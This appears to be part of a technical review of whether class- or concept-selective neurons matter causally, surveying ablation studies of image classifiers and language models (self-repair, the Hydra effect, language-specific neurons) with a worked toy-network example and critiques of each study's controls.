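Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, rank neurons by something close to a direct effect. For the concept of hate speech in GPT-2 large, their method works like this:

1. Run 2,000 hateful sentences through the model and average the last layer's activations into a single "concept vector".
2. Feed that vector into the model as if it were the vector for a word.
3. For each feed-forward neuron, set its output vector to zero and convert the layer's result straight into word probabilities, skipping all the later layers.
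4. Add up how much the log-probabilities of a list of hate-related words change, ignoring the direction of each change.

The method needs far fewer runs because it tests each neuron on one vector instead of thousands of sentences. But that vector comes from the last layer, and the first layer normally receives nothing like it. The score also isn't specific to hate. A neuron that makes "the" much more likely could rank near the top, because it makes every other word less likely, including those on the list.

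Kavuri and colleagues removed the top ten neurons and had the model predict the last token of ten hateful sentences. The average probability of the correct token fell to about 0.000005. When they instead removed the ten neurons with the longest output vectors, the average was 0.987.

The paper concludes that its neurons are strongly associated with hate speech. But the model now does worse than random guessing on tokens it had been almost certain about. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so picking one at random would give the correct token a probability of about 0.00002, four times what the model now gives it. This looks more like general damage than the loss of one concept, and telling the two apart would require running the same test on neutral sentences.

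Their test for gender has a better design. To find "male" neurons, they subtract a neuron's effect on words like "she" and "mother" from its effect on words like "he" and "father". They then used short biographies and checked whether the model gave more probability to masculine or feminine words as the next token:

| Neurons removed | Correct on men | Correct on women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
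| Top "male" neuron | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| Top 11 "male" neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| Top "female" neuron | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| Top 11 "female" neurons | 96.5% | 2.9% |

These neurons clearly have a causal role in the choice between masculine and feminine words, and a single neuron can have a very large effect. The comparison rules out damage that makes the model worse at both answers. It doesn't show that the model's use of language is otherwise intact, because the test allows only two answers and any shift towards feminine words raises the score for women.

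A third test used 561 pairs of sentences about India, each with one stereotypical sentence and one not. Removing 11 "male" neurons lowered the share of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotypical sentence from 61.3% to 50.3%. Kavuri and colleagues regard 50% as the unbiased result, but a model that could no longer tell the sentences apart would also score about 50%.

### Four cases in a small network

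A toy network shows how selectivity and effect can separate. Its output y is the logit for the word "court", and it has 104 neurons:

y = 0 · u + 4 · max(t₁, t₂) + 4 · c + 0.4 · (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀)

Half of the sentences are legal sentences. The neurons u, t₁ and t₂ are each 1 on legal sentences and 0 on others, while c is always 1. Each of the neurons s₁ to s₁₀₀ is 1 on 55% of legal sentences and 45% of others, and 0 on the rest. The last two columns give the average change in y on legal and other sentences, respectively.

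| Neurons changed | Mean difference | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| t₁ | 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / +2 |
| t₁ and t₂ | 1 each | −4 / 0 | −2 / +2 |
| c | 0 | −4 / −4 | 0 / 0 |
| s₁ | 0.1 | −0.22 / −0.18 | −0.02 / +0.02 |
| s₁ to s₁₀₀ | 0.1 each | −22 / −18 | −2 / +2 |

The neuron u is perfectly selective and has no effect, because its weight is zero. No amount of extra text would reveal this.

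The neurons t₁ and t₂ are redundant. Setting either one to zero changes nothing, because the other keeps the maximum at 1 on legal sentences, but setting both to zero removes their whole contribution. Someone who ablated each neuron separately would therefore conclude that the network uses neither. Replacing t₁ with its mean does change the output, but only on sentences that aren't about law, where the maximum rises from 0 to 0.5.

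The constant neuron c has no selectivity, yet setting it to zero lowers the output by 4 on every sentence. Setting it to its mean has no effect, because it is always at its mean. The measured effect of c therefore depends on the replacement value, but with either value it isn't specific to law.

A constant neuron could have a concept-specific effect in a network that multiplies activations. If the output were 4 · c · t₁, setting c to zero would remove the network's response to sentences about law and leave its output on other sentences unchanged. So even a selectivity score of 0 doesn't rule out a concept-specific role in a nonlinear network.

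The neurons s₁ to s₁₀₀ would all rank near the bottom by selectivity, but together they contribute as much to the difference between legal and other sentences as t₁ and t₂ do. Each has an ROC area of 0.55, while their sum has an area of about 0.92 if they vary independently. Removing any one of them reduces their joint contribution by only 1%.

### How networks make up for removed parts

The case of t₁ and t₂ has counterparts in real language models. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of information.

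"The Hydra Effect" reports that removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. This increase is called the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely token also lowered it less. Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where both were strongest.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in individual attention heads and on ordinary text. They define

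self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Researchers found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was rarely complete, and it varied so much between tokens that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

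Self-repair, in which the rest of the model makes up for a removed component, comes partly from rescaling. Before computing the logits, a language model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. If the correct token's logit is 15 and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, the rescaling alone adds about 0.3, which would offset more than half of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. They attribute another part to small sets of feed-forward neurons that differ from prompt to prompt.

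In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examine a well-known case in GPT-2 small. Given a text like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name. Removing all three lowers the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times the total damage of the separate removals.

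A backup can be impossible to identify while the main component works. Suppose t₂ in the toy network took the value 0.9 on legal sentences instead of 1. As long as t₁ is present, t₂ has a gradient of 0 and removing it changes nothing. It contributes 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 only after t₁ is removed. An unused neuron that also took the value 0.9 on those sentences would have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that any measure based on these three quantities can fail to distinguish a backup from an unused component.

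Their method therefore ranks components by how much their ablation effect grows after the main components are removed. It distinguished the known backups from other heads with an ROC area of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best measure on the intact model. As a control, they generated 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 most similar to the main heads in depth, damage to the task and change in output. Removing those sets instead gave an ROC area of 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular, not to damage in general.

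Ahmad and colleagues dispute that the network responds to damage. In their four models, they identified 81 neurons and other directions that could receive the signal from the main true-or-false neurons. Of these, 52 opposed the signal roughly in proportion to its strength, even without any intervention. Removing the signal therefore also removes the opposition, which looks like the network repairing itself. Such a neuron can be clearly selective for truth, because its activation follows that of the main neurons, even though it pushes the model away from the correct answer.

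This explanation fits the late feed-forward layers in McGrath and colleagues' model better than the attention layers that contributed more after an ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds both kinds of response. After ten attention heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the remaining components restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from components that contributed more and much of the rest from weaker suppression. Compensation also occurred when the heads stayed active but their weights were stored less precisely, so it doesn't require setting components to zero.

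Most of this evidence concerns attention heads and whole layers. A single neuron usually contributes much less, and the compensation for losing one may be smaller or absent. Still, if ablating a selective neuron has no effect, the neuron may be unused, or other components may have made up for it. To tell which, an experimenter can measure the direct effect with the later components held at their normal outputs, or ablate the neuron together with others that respond to the same sentences. Testing every combination isn't possible, since GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of feed-forward neurons alone. Sajjad and colleagues note that finding the right group of neurons by ablation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

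## Removing class-selective units from image networks

The dispute over whether selective neurons matter began in 2018, when two groups removed single units from image classifiers and drew seemingly opposite conclusions. Image classifiers suit such experiments because their classes are both the concepts and the outputs. If a unit responds to photographs of bedrooms, an experimenter can remove it and count how many bedrooms the network still recognises.

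The networks in these two papers are small by present standards, but researchers still use the papers as a starting point. For example, *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tests whether large weights matter more than small ones and defines its approach by contrast with theirs.

### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues studied why some networks do well on new images while others just memorise their training set. They found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise, lose accuracy faster as units are removed. This led them to ask whether the units a network relies on include the selective ones.

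They tested three networks: a small fully connected network for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each unit, they computed the class selectivity index, set the unit to zero, and measured how much the loss (prediction error) rose on test images.

On MNIST, a unit's class selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the damage caused by removing it, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

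Depth could explain part of the negative correlation. Units in later layers were more selective, and removing them did less damage, so pooling all the layers would give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. In separate analyses of each layer, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Results were similar with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes.

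Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explaining networks through such units could be misleading. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) later reported that the deletions improved classification in AlexNet, an early image classifier.

### Damage to individual classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how much removing units reduced accuracy on each class as well as overall. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

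One AlexNet unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

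Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit tends to reduce overall accuracy less. But the more selective the unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the class that suffered most. The size of a unit's weights predicted both the overall drop and the drop for that class.

The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over classes. With K classes of equal size,

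overall drop = (sum of the drops in each class) / K

Suppose removing unit A lowers accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percentage points and doesn't affect any other class, while removing unit B lowers accuracy on all 365 classes by 1 point. Removing A lowers overall accuracy by 50 / 365 = 0.14 points, about a seventh as much as removing B, but its effect on the worst-hit class is fifty times as large. If selective units are mostly like A and unselective ones mostly like B, higher selectivity will predict a smaller drop in overall accuracy and a larger drop in the worst-hit class.

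This explanation works less well for the smaller datasets. With ten classes, removing unit A would lower overall accuracy by a noticeable 5 points, yet Morcos and colleagues found their strongest negative correlation on CIFAR-10. Improvements in other classes may have offset some of the loss. For example, a network that stops recognising cats may also stop mistaking dogs for cats. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on a few classes rose slightly when they removed a unit. In the early layers, the less selective units may also detect edges and textures that every class needs.

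The accuracy drop in the worst-hit class is a noisy measure, because one class will always have the largest drop. If removing a unit changed each class's accuracy at random, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the largest drop among 365 classes would average about 4.4 points. Noise can't explain a drop of 50 points, but it could explain many of the small ones. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by also removing random directions in the activation space, which did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing units.

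They also tested whether selectivity can predict which class will suffer most when a unit is removed. A simple classifier trained on the selectivity scores of units from three networks named the right class for 38% of the units in two other networks. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time, so the scores contain a good deal of information about a unit's causal role, although the classifier was still wrong for most units.

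In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. This shows that a class can depend heavily on a few units, but those units are not necessarily the selective ones, because the search chose them by the effect of removing them.

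### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can only show what happens when a finished network loses a unit that the rest of the network learned to work with. It can also miss a property that matters if several units share it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training in *Selectivity considered harmful*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2021. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

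loss = classification error − α · (average class selectivity)

The average runs over the units of each hidden layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The output layer is excluded because its units must be selective for classes.

They trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of another standard network, VGG16, on CIFAR-10. Most settings had 20 training runs with different random seeds. Reducing selectivity had these effects on test accuracy:

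| Network | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6-fold (0.35 to 0.22) | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | 3-fold (0.35 to 0.12) | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | about 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20 | about 20-fold | about −2 points |
| VGG16 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 10-fold | about −1 point |

ResNet50's accuracy also rose by more than 1 point with lower selectivity. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. In ResNet18, the decline was significant even at the smallest value tested, α = 0.1, and at α = 5 accuracy fell from about 52% to about 25%.

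A network could keep class-selective signals despite the penalty by spreading each one over several units, so that the combination was selective but no single unit was. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the most selective combinations of units. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So the penalty mostly reduced selectivity rather than just moving it into combinations of units.

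These results show that a network can learn to classify images well with much less class selectivity than it normally develops. They don't show whether an ordinary network uses its selective units. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that networks trained with the penalty may have learned different solutions, so removing selective units from an ordinary network could still impair it.

The harm from extra selectivity is also weak evidence that any particular selective unit does harm. The reward pushes each unit in every hidden layer towards a single class, including early units that would otherwise detect edges in images of every class, so the experiment measures the harm from forcing selectivity on the whole network.

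Class selectivity also differs from concept selectivity. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals and four are vehicles. A unit that took the value 1 on every animal and 0 on every vehicle would be a perfect animal detector. But its average would be 1 on its top class and 5/9 = 0.56 on the other nine, so its class selectivity index would be only 0.44 / 1.56 = 0.29. A network trained with a penalty on class selectivity can therefore still develop units like this. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

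### Selective units early in training

It is unclear why networks develop class-selective units if they can do without them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, investigated this question in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). They followed ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images).

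ResNet-50 has four successive modules, each containing many layers. Average selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell and then levelled off in the first three modules, but it stayed high in the last.

The researchers then removed units at different points in training, starting with the most selective ones or in random order. In the first and third modules, removing selective units did more damage early in training than later, though the trend was less clear in the second. The damage from removing random units stayed about the same throughout training. But in these three modules, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones at every stage. In the last module, removing selective units did more damage throughout training.

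A second experiment applied the penalty on selectivity strongly (α = −20) to the first three modules. Networks trained with the penalty from the start did significantly worse than networks without it. Networks that trained normally for at least one epoch before the penalty began did almost as well as those without it. When the researchers switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover.

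Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in the early and middle layers are mostly left over from the start of training, when the network needed them. They suggest that these units provide a crude shortcut early in training. At that stage the network is close to linear, and its early and late layers represent images similarly, so later layers could pass on class information from earlier ones.

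The ablations and the timing of the penalty both support this account, but neither shows that early training depends on selectivity itself. A strong extra term in the loss could disrupt the first epoch for other reasons. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also made the networks much worse, as one would expect if any large disturbance at that stage does harm.

### Removing groups of selective units

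Removing units in groups makes it harder for the remaining units to compensate. Leavitt and Morcos report that Amjad and colleagues (2018) found no benefit from selectivity when they removed single units, but found signs of a benefit when they removed many units cumulatively.

For each class and layer, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022, *Much Easier Said Than Done*) sorted the units into four equal bands by selectivity, then split each band into four equal groups by average activation. Their measure of selectivity is essentially the mean-difference score, with one class as the concept. They set one group at a time to zero and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

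The tests covered 50 classes in AlexNet and eight classes in each of three other networks. In all four, a class's rank dropped most when the units removed were both highly selective and highly active. Removing this group from one AlexNet layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while "junco", a kind of bird, never fell more than 60. Removing other selective groups often had little effect. Units that were much less active on the target class than on other classes were very useful to a probe trained to recognise it, but removing them did not affect how well the network identified the class. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2 the pattern was weaker, and removing some other groups also had an effect.

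Hayne and colleagues conclude that selectivity predicts damage only in combination with activity. This is less certain because setting very active units to zero disturbs the network more, which may account for some of the damage, and because selectivity and activity are linked. Activations in these networks are almost never negative, so a unit that averages 10 more on bookcases than on other images must average at least 10 on bookcases. The most selective units are therefore likely to be in the most active group. The study also measured only the damage to the target class, so it can't show whether the effect was specific to that class.

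Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, compared choosing units by their activations with choosing them by their estimated effects. They used a gradient-based method to estimate how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the network's top-scoring class on 50,000 images. They then trained one sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together and another to find groups that tend to activate together. For each class, they removed the leading channels of the group that correlated best with that class.

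When channels were grouped by their contributions to the class score rather than by their activations, fewer had to be removed before the network stopped recognizing the target class. For the "black widow" class, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on other classes. One likely reason is that a channel can be very active on a class and still lower its score, which activations alone can't reveal.

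Two other studies from 2026 give more support to a causal role for selective units. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) tested a sound classifier. Removing 22 units that responded to both angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on those two emotions and changed accuracy on others only slightly. Removing random units had smaller and more scattered effects. Here too, removing units helped some classes, as accuracy on country and pop improved when class-specific units were removed in a music test.

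*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) studied a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet, with face-selective units clustered together. Suppressing the top 10% of these units impaired face recognition. The paper reports that face recognition did not depend on the regions selective for other categories, such as bodies or scenes. This is good evidence that the face-selective units have a specific causal role, although a clustered model may concentrate a function in fewer units than an ordinary network does.

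### The share of a unit's effect on its top images

People usually name a unit after the images that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's causal effect those images account for. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded its impact on every image, defined as the average of the change in accuracy and the change in loss, each as a fraction of the network's total. The "Top Impact" of a unit is then

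TI(β) = (sum of |impact| over the top β of images) / (sum of |impact| over all images)

where β is a fraction of the dataset, starting with the images that activate the unit most. If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The averages over units were:

| Most activating images | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
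| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Removing a unit has about eight times as much effect on the 100 images that activate it most as on an average image, so high activation is associated with a larger effect. But more than 98% of the total effect occurs on other images. The dataset has 50 images per class, so if a unit was most active on one class and affected only that class, all of its effect would be on those 100 images.

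This is compatible with severe damage to a single class. Suppose removing a unit lowers accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and raises or lowers accuracy on each of the other 364 classes by 1 point. The absolute changes add up to 414 points, and waterfalls account for only 12% of them. Top Impact also uses absolute changes, so small changes that cancel out in the overall accuracy still count towards the total. It therefore describes how widely a unit's influence spreads, and a low value doesn't rule out a strong effect on one concept.

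Some of the remaining effect may involve other concepts. Oikarinen and Weng describe one unit in the last block that activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at the images that activate it most would call it a skiing unit, and might not check whether removing it also changes how the network classifies dogs.

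## Removing concept-selective neurons from language models

When an experimenter removes a unit selective for bedrooms from an image classifier, the change in accuracy on bedrooms directly measures the effect. Language models are harder to test because a predicted word can be wrong in many ways unrelated to the concept. For example, if removing a neuron selective for past tense makes a model write "and" instead of "made", the error is not about tense.

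In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) designed a measure that separates errors about the concept from other errors. They also ranked neurons by the difference in their mean activations, so their study is the most direct test of the mean-difference score in a language model.

### Ranking neurons by the difference in means

Antverg and Belinkov studied grammatical attributes of words, such as number, gender and tense. For each value z that an attribute can take, they computed a neuron's mean activation q(z) over the words with that value. The neuron's score is

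r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. For an attribute with two values, such as singular and plural, this is the mean-difference score without its sign. For an attribute with three values, a neuron that averages 0, 1 and 3 on them gets 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Antverg and Belinkov called this ranking Probeless, the name that Fan and colleagues later used.

They compared it with two probe-based rankings. The Linear ranking uses the weights of a linear probe. The Gaussian ranking uses a probe that treats each neuron's activations as normally distributed, and at each step adds the neuron that most improves the probe.

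The data covered 13 attributes in nine languages, including Arabic and Turkish. The models were M-BERT and XLM-R, which are both multilingual, and the neurons were the 768 output dimensions of each of layers 2, 7 and 12. There were 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer for each model.

Probeless often picked the same neurons in different languages. In layer 7 of M-BERT, its top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and its top 100 in French had 70 in common, whereas two random lists would share 13.

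The other two rankings usually did better than Probeless when a probe had to predict the attribute from the top neurons alone. But probe accuracy was a poor way to judge a ranking. In some combinations, the Gaussian probe did better with the worst-ranked neurons than the linear probe did with its own best neurons. The Gaussian probe also had lower selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense, so some of its accuracy probably came from memorising each word's label.

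### Setting neurons to zero and shifting them

To find out which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top k neurons in a word's representation, ran the remaining layers, and checked which word the model produced at that position. They did not mask the word, so the model only had to reproduce it.

An output counted as a success if it had the same dictionary form as the original word but a different value of the attribute. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "prepared" does not. The interventions covered only English, Spanish and French because the software for analysing the output words supported only those languages.

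In most combinations, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, did not change the model's error rate. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words such as "and" or "if", and after 600 to 700 neurons were zeroed it mostly produced punctuation. The three rankings did about equally well, and in some combinations zeroing a ranking's lowest neurons had a larger effect than zeroing its highest. By this test, a high mean-difference score gives almost no information about a neuron's causal role.

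The second intervention shifts each selected neuron towards its average for another value of the attribute:

new activation = old activation + α · (q(z′) − q(z))

The coefficient α falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. If the top neuron's activation averages 0.2 on masculine words and 0.5 on feminine ones, changing a masculine word to feminine adds 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 to the activation, which takes it far above the feminine average.

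Shifting neurons had a much larger effect than zeroing them. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons changed 49% of the output words, and 37% of all outputs were successes. Zeroing the same 50 neurons changed 1% of the words and produced no successes. The table gives the share of successes in M-BERT at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets.

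| Attribute and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number, 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number, 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
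| Spanish gender, 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Probeless had the highest share of successes in five of the nine rows, and it never needed more neurons than another ranking. In XLM-R, Linear and Probeless both did better than Gaussian. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses, and that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. For example, the Gaussian ranking gave probes the best small sets of neurons but did worst in most of the interventions.

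The comparison favours Probeless, however, because Probeless ranks neurons by the difference in means, and the size of each shift depends on that same difference. For an attribute with two values, no other choice of 50 neurons would move the word's representation as far. A larger shift should produce more successes but also more errors of other kinds, and Probeless did have a higher overall error rate than the other rankings. A fairer test would give every ranking the same total shift.

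The bias affects only the comparison between rankings. Moving 30 to 80 neurons along their difference in means changed the grammar of a quarter to nearly half of the words without changing their dictionary forms, so these neurons can influence the attribute as a group.

### Units that respond to sentences

Ablation had far larger effects in a study that selected units for language as a whole. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed the contrast neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, then ranked units at the output of every layer by the t-statistic for the difference between the two sets. With 240 texts in each set, t is about eleven times the standardised difference d, so both give the same ranking.

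They then ablated the top units in ten models, including Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, and tested the models on three language benchmarks. Removing 0.125% of the units (164 of 131,072 in one Llama model) caused a large drop in performance on all three benchmarks (a standardised effect of 0.8). Removing the same number of random units had a small effect (0.1).

The damage is also easy to see in the models' output. With the top 1% of language units removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With a random 1% of units removed, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

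These results leave little doubt that selecting units by their responses can find ones that a model needs. They are weaker evidence that the units are specific to language, because a model that can only write "fool" would fail any task that requires text. On GLUE, one of the benchmarks, performance fell much more for judging grammar and sentiment than for two inference tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tasks may rely on other units, but the drop would also be smaller on a task where the model did little better than chance to begin with.

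The control may also be too weak. The random units came from anywhere else in the model, without matching for layer or activation size. A dimension of the residual stream also keeps much of its value from one layer to the next, so a highly selective dimension probably appears on the list at several layers. Ablating the listed units would then hold that dimension at zero through much of the model, while ablating random units would rarely do this to any dimension.

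AlKhamissi and colleagues also used contrasts from neuroscience to search for units selective for reasoning and for social inference. Removing the reasoning units did significantly more damage than removing random units in only three of the ten models, and removing the social inference units did so in only four. The same selection method therefore found units with a clear causal role for one broad concept but, in most models, not for the other two.

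### Neurons for one sense of a word

A narrower concept makes it easier to check whether an effect is specific. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, which compares two senses of a word such as "bank", calls a feed-forward neuron sense-selective if its mean activations for the two senses differ by more than two standard deviations. For a typical word, fewer than 1% of neurons in each layer of GPT-2 meet this criterion. A neuron counts as sense-blind if the difference is below half a standard deviation and its activation is above the median.

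The researchers set each group of neurons to its mean at the position of the word and measured how much the model's whole output distribution changed. In models of up to 345 million parameters, removing sense-selective neurons changed the output three to five times as much as removing the same number of sense-blind or random neurons. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

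All of these effects were small. The KL divergence between the output distributions before and after removal was between 0.0001 and 0.001. A value of 0.001 is roughly equivalent to changing the odds between two words from 50/50 to 52/48. The researchers attribute the small effects to how few neurons they removed, about 50 from layers of 3,000 to 20,000.

A further experiment in GPT-2 removed 142 neurons per group across all layers and measured perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. The averages over 53 words were:

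| Neurons removed | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the neurons for sense B clearly hurt the model's performance on sense B and barely changed it on sense A. The result for sense A is less convincing. Removing the selective neurons changed perplexity on sense A by 0.55, but removing random neurons changed it by 0.64 in the opposite direction, so an effect of about half a point could be noise.

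A separate test on new sentences gives clearer evidence that sense-selective neurons have a specific effect on the choice of sense. GPT-2 preferred words that fit the right sense 73% of the time. Removing sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while removing sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1. Even without the selective neurons, the model still preferred the fitting words more often than not.

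### Neurons for one language

Studies of language-specific neurons in multilingual models provide the clearest case of selective neurons that seem to do nothing. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tested neurons chosen by LAPE, the entropy score that is best when a neuron fires for few languages. They compared these with random neurons and with neurons chosen by their own method, which has three steps:

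1. Divide the model's output score among its neurons, working backwards layer by layer so that the total stays the same (layer-wise relevance propagation).
2. For each neuron and language, collect these shares over many texts and compute their kurtosis, which is high when a neuron contributes an average amount to most texts and an extreme amount to a few.
3. Select neurons whose kurtosis is high for the target language compared with the others.

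The experiment set each group of neurons to zero in LLaMA2-7B and tested the model on a multiple-choice exam in each language. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The random groups match the others in size.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
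| Random, for English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Random, for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |

Removing the LAPE neurons did less damage than removing random ones in all nine comparisons. This fits what Zhao and colleagues found when they used the same score for emotions. The likely reason in both cases is that many of the selected neurons may hardly ever fire.

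CRANE's own neurons clearly matter more, but the evidence that they are language-specific is mixed. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered English accuracy by 10.6 points, almost as much as removing the English neurons did (11.0). Removing the Chinese neurons hurt performance in Chinese less than in the other two languages.

Le and Li measure specificity with a score that rises with the damage to the target language and falls with the worst damage to any other language. They write that CRANE's neurons score higher than random ones in every setting, but in their table CRANE's Chinese neurons score 0.078 and the random ones score 0.153.

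The exams also differ in how far accuracy can fall before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The intact model scores 20.8 points above that level in English but only 9.7 points above it in Chinese. Removing CRANE's English neurons eliminated 53% of this margin in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese. By this measure, removing the "English" neurons affected English least. Only the Vietnamese neurons affected their own language most in both raw points and share of the margin.

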